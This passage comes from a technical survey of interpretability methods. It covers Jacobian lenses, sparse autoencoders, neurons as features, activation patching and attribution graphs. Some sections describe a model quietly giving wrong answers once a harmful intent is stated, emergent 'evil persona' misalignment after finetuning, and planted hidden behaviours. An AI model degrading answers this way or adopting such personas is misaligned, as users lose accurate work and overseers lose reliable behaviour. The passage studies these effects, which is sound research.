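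Because of these changes, the R-lens no longer measures the exact linear effect of an activation, so clearer words alone wouldn't show that its directions are better. *R-lens* therefore also ablated the directions for intermediate concepts on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing the original lens's directions.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. Some token positions give very noisy Jacobians, which distort an average that weights all positions equally. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also uses the changes from the R-lens and filters out spurious tokens.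 The result is still one matrix per layer, and it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. They present this work as preliminary. Learning the weights also requires some measure of a good readout, so this is another point where human choices can affect the results.

### Large effects and ordinary use

A search by effect can favour directions that contribute almost nothing to the model's normal behaviour. Suppose moving an activation by one unit along direction A changes the output by 10, while the same movement along direction B changes it by 1. If activations on ordinary inputs vary by only 0.01 units along A but by 2 units along B, then A typically changes the output by 0.1 and B by 2. A search that moves activations a fixed distance would choose A, although B has a much larger effect on the output in normal use.

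*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divides the linear part of a direction's effect into a capacity for influence, the responsiveness of a concept, and alignment with that concept. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. But these connections are part of the model's weights, so they exist even if no ordinary input ever activates the feature.

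Early critics of unsupervised steering vectors objected that an optimised vector may show what the network could do after a modification instead of what it does now. Even a network with random weights will produce a chosen fact if someone optimises its input to produce it. Mack and Turner's search is less open to this objection because it doesn't aim for any particular output, so a coherent behaviour is unlikely to come from the optimisation alone. The planted behaviours are even better evidence because they existed before the search.

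One proposed remedy is to fit a statistical model to ordinary activations and penalise vectors that lead to unlikely ones. This should remove many artefacts, but it could also hide behaviours the search is meant to find, such as a planted response to a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts may never produce similar activations. Another proposal is to look for a prompt that produces the same change as the vector. A natural prompt would be good evidence that the change reflects a real part of the model. An optimised string of odd tokens would be much weaker evidence, because such strings can make a model do many things.

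A model can also use a direction for one task but not another. In the Claude experiments, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on that direction. An ablation therefore has to be tested on the task of interest, because a direction the model needs to answer a question about a text may be irrelevant to continuing it.

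## Sparse autoencoders and individual neurons as sources of features

A search by effect returns a few directions at a time and favours those with large effects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many thousands of directions at once from ordinary activations, without anyone first choosing a property to look for. These directions are candidate features, because training doesn't label them or test whether the model uses them. In 2026, several researchers argued that an SAE is often unnecessary because a language model's own neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had assumed.

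### How an autoencoder describes an activation

An SAE is a small network that describes an activation h with a few entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds h from that description. The first part, the encoder, calculates a value for each entry:

a = σ(Wh + b).

W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry j also has a direction dⱼ of length 1. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry's value and adds up the results, along with a fixed vector c:

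ĥ = Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ + c.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the following loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the values of the active entries, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a small dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane: (1, 0) for "Spanish", (−0.5, 0.87) for "cooking" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "code". Suppose also that the encoder projects the activation onto each direction, and that b and c are zero. A Spanish sentence whose activation is (2, 0) has projections of 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative projections to zero gives (2, 0, 0), which rebuilds the activation exactly.

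The values (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild it exactly, because the three directions add up to zero, but they would describe the sentence as partly cooking and partly code. The penalty favours the simpler description, adding 2λ to the loss instead of 5λ.

The encoder is less accurate when features occur together. A Spanish recipe with a value of 2 for "Spanish" and 1 for "cooking" lies at (1.5, 0.87). Its projections onto the three feature directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder gives "Spanish" a value of 1.5 instead of 2 and "cooking" a value of 0 instead of 1. Directions in a real model usually overlap far less than these, which makes such errors smaller.

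The penalty also pulls active entries below their best fit. For the Spanish sentence, the loss is lowest when the entry is 2 − λ/2 instead of 2. Newer designs avoid this by changing σ. TopK keeps the k highest values and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

### Data, names and lost information

Training an SAE takes far more data than finding a direction by contrast. One SAE for Llama-3.1-8B represents activations with 4,096 coordinates using 131,072 entries, about 64 of which are active at a time. It was trained on 500 million activations, whereas a persona vector, which is found by contrast, takes about 200 answers.

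Those activations need no labels, but the result is a list of directions identified only by number. To name an entry, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask another language model what the passages have in common. The resulting name can be wrong. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe an entry whose name referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but further tests suggested that the entry responded mainly to informal French.

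Their agent revises each name up to four times and tests every version on 12 texts that should activate the entry and 12 that shouldn't. A revised name ranked first for 64% of entries with GPT-4o mini and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But this compares one original name with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80% of the time, so the percentages are weak evidence that revising helps. Some entries also fit no single name. For one, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did almost equally well.

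The reconstruction loses information too. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the original activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting worse predictions into an equivalent loss of computing power is difficult to do well. The estimate is also limited to the autoencoders of 2024, but it shows why a small reconstruction error can still matter for the model's predictions.

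However, a dictionary can contain entries for properties that nobody asked about. While looking for entries related to harmful behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers found one that was most active on requests for nonsense. When they steered the model with it and asked how to make a quick buck, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a temporal rift. An instruction shift would reveal this direction only if someone had thought to ask for nonsense.

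### Detecting and steering known concepts

SAEs did poorly in the best-known test against simpler methods. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from the published names of SAE entries for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma served as examples without it. The test set also had harder negative examples, which used a word related to the concept with a different meaning.

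The difference of means depends on these labelled examples, whereas the basic SAE method uses none and takes the entry that supplied the concept's name. The table gives averages over two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve. The steering score ranges from 0 to 2 and combines a judge's ratings for the concept, fluency and following the request. It is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

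| Method | Labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE entry chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier on word counts | Yes | 0.914 | – |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | No | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE entry chosen by name | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |

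The difference of means had the highest average detection score, but its lead over the probe was not statistically significant. Prompting was by far the best way to steer. The SAE methods were well behind on both tasks.

Much of the gap in detection comes from the labels. When Wu, Arora and colleagues used the same 144 examples to choose an entry from the dictionary, its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore usually contained an entry that tracked the concept well, but often under a different name. PCA on unlabelled pairs did about as badly as the entries chosen by name. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the smaller model's SAEs, which came from the base version but were tested on the chat version.

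A classifier that used only word counts, without the model's activations, scored 0.914, so vocabulary alone was enough to detect most of the concepts. The other scores should therefore be interpreted cautiously. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the published names lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. A benchmark of abstract concepts might rank the methods differently.

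Bad names explain the steering results less well, since entries chosen with labels steered slightly worse than those chosen by name. The linear probe shows the same split between detection and steering, with almost the best detection score but a lower steering score than the SAEs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave SAEs a more favourable test by training probes on their entries. They used 113 datasets and looked at conditions where a readable dictionary might help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of text. The SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results.

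### Many dictionaries for one model

More than one dictionary can also describe the same model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. One SAE, trained on activations from part of Llama 3 8B, had 131,000 entries, and only about 30% of them recurred in another run.

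The training objective can favour entries that don't match the model's features. Suppose a model represents "Spanish" and "cooking" along two directions at right angles, each with a value of 1 in a Spanish recipe. Using one entry for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single "Spanish recipe" entry, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. If Spanish recipes are common and the dictionary has room, training may therefore add an entry for the combination, even though the model has no separate feature for it. A larger dictionary can hold more of these entries, so its size affects how finely it divides a concept.

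An SAE needs no labels, but the choice of training text also affects what it can find. In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs trained on general web text revealed far fewer entries related to misaligned behaviour than those trained on chats.

An SAE also assumes that features add up and that a larger value means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found vectors that violate both assumptions. One steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors steer towards different tasks, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained these vectors, so they may not resemble anything in ordinary activations. But they show that testing a direction at one strength doesn't establish what it does at another.

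### Discovery instead of detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. If a researcher can already name a concept and collect examples of it, a method trained on those examples has an advantage over an SAE. An SAE should be more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts to look for. AxBench can't test this, because all its tasks start from a named concept.

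Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also built an agent to find relevant entries among the 131,072. The agent compares how active each entry is on different groups of prompts, such as Spanish text and text in other languages, and a judge model then keeps between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates. For five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content, the remaining entries were more active on the intended prompts than on random ones. But someone had chosen each category beforehand, so this is closer to searching for a known concept than to discovering an unknown one.

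Better evidence comes from models whose behaviour has changed for unknown reasons. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and traced much of it to a few SAE features for "misaligned personas", such as toxic or sarcastic characters. Nobody had given the SAE examples of these characters or suggested that they were involved.

### Reading a model difference through a dictionary

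A later experiment tried the same approach on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after finetuning them on bad medical advice. It combines a difference of means with a dictionary:

1. Run the original and finetuned models on the same prompts, and record each activation at the last token before the reply.
2. Subtract the original model's mean activation from the finetuned model's. The result, δ, is the average change.
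3. Calculate the cosine similarity between δ and the direction of every dictionary entry, and keep the 200 entries with the highest scores.
4. Have Claude name these entries from the texts that activate them most, then steer the original model with each one to see whether its answers to 32 multiple-choice questions become more misaligned.

In Llama's layer 11, the 200 entries included one active on prompts asking a model to play an evil character, one for psychological manipulation, and one for opposites. In Qwen's layer 15, they included entries for sadism, fictional villains and sarcasm. A persona vector would merge these into one direction for "evil". The dictionary keeps them separate, which suggests what the change consists of and fits the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that "evil" may cover several features.

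The list of 200 is not evidence by itself, because some entries will always score highest. In 4,096 dimensions, about 200 of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine above 0.046 with any given vector. The researchers also chose the ten most interesting entries by judgement, based partly on Claude's ratings of their relevance to misalignment. Ablating those ten entries at a single layer provided stronger evidence, because it substantially reduced the number of misaligned answers while the text stayed coherent, though some misalignment remained.

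Many of the same entries also became stronger in a model finetuned on good medical advice, though usually by less, so a rise in the "evil character" entry doesn't show that the finetuning data were harmful. One possible explanation is that chat training suppresses these characters and any further finetuning weakens the suppression. Repeating the finetuning with three random seeds gave fairly similar lists, so the lists are less likely to be due to chance in a single run.

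The same calculation could help answer the main question about MAG. LeVi and colleagues could compare the verdict contrast for the desert question with the entries in a dictionary for the same layer. If the closest entries were active on any text where the right answer was "yes", the contrast would mostly be an answer direction. If they were active on text about camels and sand, the contrast would contain at least some of the concept.

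### An instruction as a set of entries

An instruction shift can also be broken down by finding which entries the instruction switches on. *SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ran Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 texts with and without an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French", and scored each entry by the share of texts on which it was active only with the instruction. This score misses entries that were already active and only became stronger.

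He et al. used six versions of each instruction, including some in Chinese, German and Japanese. They report that a difference of means computed from only one wording barely carried over to a paraphrase of the same instruction. MAG may have the same problem because it uses one wording per question.

For the French instruction, the second-ranked entry in the smaller Gemma's last layer promoted words like "French" and "Paris". The fourteenth and fifteenth promoted "here" and names from computer code. When He and colleagues steered with one entry, the model never translated, and with up to five it almost never did. Steering with fifteen worked best, with about 25% of answers fully correct and 70% at least partly following the instruction. Results were worse with 30.

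They conclude that a model represents an instruction through several concepts at once. That may be true, but the scoring and the choice of layer make the experiment less convincing. One answer that counted as partly following an instruction to include the word "Sunday" was "To Include Sunday in text, please provide more information", which is only about the task. A failed translation just repeated the word "translation". We would expect both outputs if entries in the last layer directly raised the scores of words in the instruction. Steering one layer earlier cut the share of at least partly successful answers from 64% to 33%, and steering at layers before that failed.

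### The case for neurons

A neuron is a unit in a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. In most current models, it computes one number from the activation h,

n = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h),

and adds n·w to the residual stream. Here g, u and w are fixed vectors, and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for strongly positive ones. The first factor therefore works like a gate. When it is open, the sign of u · h decides whether the neuron adds w or its opposite, and the two signs are known as the neuron's poles. Each neuron thus comes with a ready-made direction, w, and a measure of when the model uses it.

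Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons was superposition. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the question.

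According to Cammarata, most of a neuron's apparently unrelated meanings arise as its original function spreads to similar cases. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata stresses that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single function.

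The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons' effect comes from their strong activations. For each strong activation, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons contributed to it and which later ones responded to it. They then grouped each neuron's activations by the similarity of their traces. Most neurons had either a single group or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

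AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a vague description like "place names in the American West" would separate a Colorado neuron's passages from most random text. A harder test was to predict the neuron's value at each token from its description. Replacing the real values with the predicted ones where the neuron was strongly active undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture more than a few memorable examples.

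*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. It uses the Jacobian lens to turn a neuron's output vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

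In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than saying that each neuron has one meaning. Because w is fixed, a neuron can only add the same vector or its opposite, and the test checks whether that vector mixes concepts. The "John" neuron passes the test, but someone who sees it active can't tell whether the text is about hacking or the Bible. The lens could also miss a second contribution that has no one-word name.

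Shone and Dunlap found that neuron outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### How far the neuron results extend

A small share of neurons can still be a very large number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose twentyfold. The other families without experts showed the same pattern:

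| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, even if each is accurate. A researcher interested in one behaviour may need only a small fraction of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries, so switching to an SAE wouldn't necessarily shorten the list.

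The figure of 92.2% also depends on the type of model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, unchanged. When inneratom-ai included it, the same model kept about 18% of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8%. The router may also send similar tokens to the same expert, which would make the neurons there look more specialised than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective as the router did. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

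Other objections concern the choice of texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a more basic gap in how researchers match neurons to concepts. Before claiming that a neuron detects "for" loops in code, researchers should also test it on the word "for" where it doesn't start a loop and on code without loops, but few studies do either.

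The disagreement is partly about which part of the network one means. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression because many neurons write to the same coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has about 459,000 neurons writing to 4,096 coordinates. Linsefors also argues that packing extra features into both would cause too much interference. If this is right, a dictionary could still be useful for residual-stream activations, such as those behind instruction shifts and persona vectors, even if it isn't needed for neurons.

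Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested how useful neurons are in practice. They chose neurons without labelled examples, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The dictionary did this too for the model finetuned on bad medical advice, but it first had to be trained on 500 million activations.

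## Circuit analysis of a behaviour

Finding a direction or describing a neuron leaves most of the computation unexplained. Even if the verdict contrast for LeVi and colleagues' desert question represents "desert", it doesn't show which parts of the network computed that a camel belongs in a desert, or which later parts use that result to choose between "yes" and "no". Circuit analysis aims to identify both sets of parts, one behaviour at a time. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together compute the behaviour. Researchers usually look for one by changing components and measuring the effect on the output.

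### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two closely matched inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The instruction shift also compares two matched inputs, but patching puts the difference back into the model one component at a time.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's success by the logit difference, its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

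The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The search for the heads that matter goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The copy has the same grammar but no single right answer.
2. Run the original again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its output from the copy. Let the replacement affect the final scores only directly, without passing through other heads.
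3. Measure how far the logit difference falls. Repeat this for every head and average over many sentences.
4. Take the heads with the largest effects and look for earlier heads that influence them in the same way.

The restriction in step 2 makes this "path patching". Ordinary activation patching lets every later head respond to the change, so it can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that only passes information to another head.

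Wang and colleagues found that the model detects a repeated name, excludes it and copies the remaining one. Three "name mover" heads in the late layers attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Four earlier heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. They rely on even earlier heads, which detect that "John" occurs twice.

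Patching can also show what kind of information one head passes to another. The early heads could pass on the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. To find out which, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences where only one of these had changed. Changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four middle heads, while changing the name had less than 8%. The early heads therefore mostly pass on the position, which a search of their outputs for a "John" direction would miss.

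### Testing a circuit

The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. A smaller circuit that left out several kinds of head came even closer to the full model, so matching the model's performance is not enough to show which heads belong in the explanation.

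One reason is redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. In a stricter test, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. Performance was similar for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the set with the largest difference in performance, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The circuit also doesn't explain what the MLPs do, because the researchers left them in place. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

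The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model excludes repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

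### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large component that can do many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from smaller parts and include the MLPs. They first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In their "cross-layer" version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A concept repeated over several layers can then appear as a single feature. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on each token.

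The transcoder is an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only 50% of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the difference between the real and rebuilt MLP outputs as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. These corrections guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that both reach the output in the same way.

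With these parts frozen, the contributions to a feature's input simply add up. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is how much one unit of it adds to the target's input on this prompt. Take the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and suppose that a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to the score for "basketball". A "sport" feature has an activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4, and an error term adds 0.2. The two edges are 1.2 and 0.6, and the total is 2.0, so the player accounts for 60% of it. The real graph also has one path from the player and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly changed the score for "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other path.

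A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute size of each edge and scale the edges so that those entering any node sum to one. If A is the matrix of these values, A² covers all two-step paths, A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The sum

B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives each node's total influence on the output, and they keep the nodes with the most. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Because the calculation ignores signs, two paths that cancel each other would both count as influential.

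A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so it needs to be tested by intervening on that model. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had computed the last digit from 9+9 but kept the right approximate size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph identified the two kinds of path correctly but did not predict every effect of the interventions.

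### What the graphs leave out

Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path that leads back to one ends there. In one example graph, before pruning, only 61% of the total influence ran from input to output entirely through features. The problem is worse on unusual text. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

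Attribution graphs also show only active features, so they can miss features whose inactivity matters. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku and found that features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Although the method traces single prompts, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find the suppressed features.

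Freezing the attention weights leaves a larger gap. A graph can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token. Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature for text that follows "(B)" but omitted the step where the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

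### Harm pressure

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers, with and without a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the statement was included.

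A model that reliably withheld the right answer would score close to 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The overall figure therefore looks more like interference than a consistent strategy, though Haiku could also have withheld answers on roughly half the questions and answered the rest normally.

To look inside the attention step, Goel and colleagues used features from a dictionary trained on the model's activations. An attention head calculates a query from the token that is looking for information and a key from each token it could attend to. The dot product of the two is the attention score. If the activations at both tokens are sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

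score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key token, and Mᵢⱼ is a fixed number for that head and pair of features. A positive Mᵢⱼ raises attention and a negative one lowers it. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, a query feature for needing an answer combines with a "correct answer" feature on the right option, and certain heads move information about that option to the query token.

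Haiku could have gone wrong in at least three places. The harmful statement might have changed which answer the model represented as correct, but the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, although it was weaker than usual. The heads might have picked the right option and a later layer reversed the choice, but then the heads would still have attended more to the right option, and often they didn't. The remaining possibility was that something interfered with the heads' attention.

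The main suspected cause of the errors was a query feature that, in ordinary conversations, is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. Goel and colleagues call it "refuse and redirect". Steering against this feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. Steering only the queries of some heads in the middle layers had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through those heads' attention.

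The "refuse and redirect" feature interacted with "harm detection" features on the tokens the heads might attend to, while its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible. The interaction with "harm detection" lowered attention, and was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. As a made-up example of how this could change the answer, suppose the usual mechanism adds 4 to the attention score of the right option, and the interaction subtracts 5 from any option on which "harm detection" is active, which at first is only the right one.

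| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 4 | 0 | Right option |
| Harmful statement | −1 | 0 | Wrong option |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 4 | 0 | Right option |
| "Harm detection" added to the wrong option | −1 | −5 | Right option |
| "Harm detection" removed from the right option | 4 | 0 | Right option |

Goel and colleagues tried the last three changes on Haiku. Adding "harm detection" to the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, a surprising result that the proposed mechanism explains well. But removing it from the right option didn't reliably help. They suggest that several features across many layers may represent harm, so suppressing one isn't enough. The parts of the activations that the dictionary didn't reconstruct also interacted with "refuse and redirect", in ways the researchers haven't worked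 out.

They present the work as preliminary, and it lacks some useful controls. Steering against other refusal features at the same strength would show how much of the recovery is specific to this one. Another useful check would be whether the 7% of questions that stayed wrong after steering are the same 7% on which the "correct answer" feature favoured the wrong option. If so, steering fixed every case in which the model still represented the right answer. It is also unknown how the mechanism arose. The base model answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements, so later training either created the mechanism or extended it to these questions.

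### What subtraction alone would have shown

The harmful statement plays the same role as the added instruction in MAG, so a researcher could subtract the activations on prompts without the statement from those on prompts with it. The mean shift at the last token would probably include the "refuse and redirect" direction, because that feature was active throughout the dataset. It would also include the effects of the harmful topic and the longer prompt. Subtracting this shift at a middle layer might restore many of the correct answers. Computing the shift would take only 129 pairs of runs and no dictionary.

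The mean shift couldn't distinguish between the three explanations, because each predicts a change in the last token's activation that favours the wrong answer. Comparing the shifts for the questions Haiku got wrong with those for the questions it still got right would be more informative. It might reveal a difference in the strength of refusal, but it wouldn't show whether that difference had caused the errors.

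Activations at other positions would help. For example, a probe trained on ordinary questions could test whether the activations still distinguished the right option from the others after the harmful statement. But in Goel and colleagues' explanation, a feature at the last token matters because of another feature at an answer option. A difference recorded at one readout point can result from this interaction without showing that it took place.

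### What circuit analysis requires

The researcher has to choose the prompts, the output to explain, a measure of success and usually a contrasting input. The choice of measure matters. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The second study may have counted an answer as correct only if the model ranked the right name above every other token. A circuit that explains the choice between two names need not explain why the model produces a name at all.

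Researchers also have to label the components correctly. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several arithmetic features when they relied only on the texts that activated them. For example, they labelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one that represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct this by testing every two-digit addition, but nobody can test every possible context for a feature about refusal.

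Circuit analysis is also slow, because a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and no automatic method grouped similar features well enough to replace manual sorting. Better tools have reduced the effort somewhat. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library that produces attribution graphs for open models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which uses a single run to trace why attention heads attend where they do, without patching or a replacement model.

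### Explaining more than one completion

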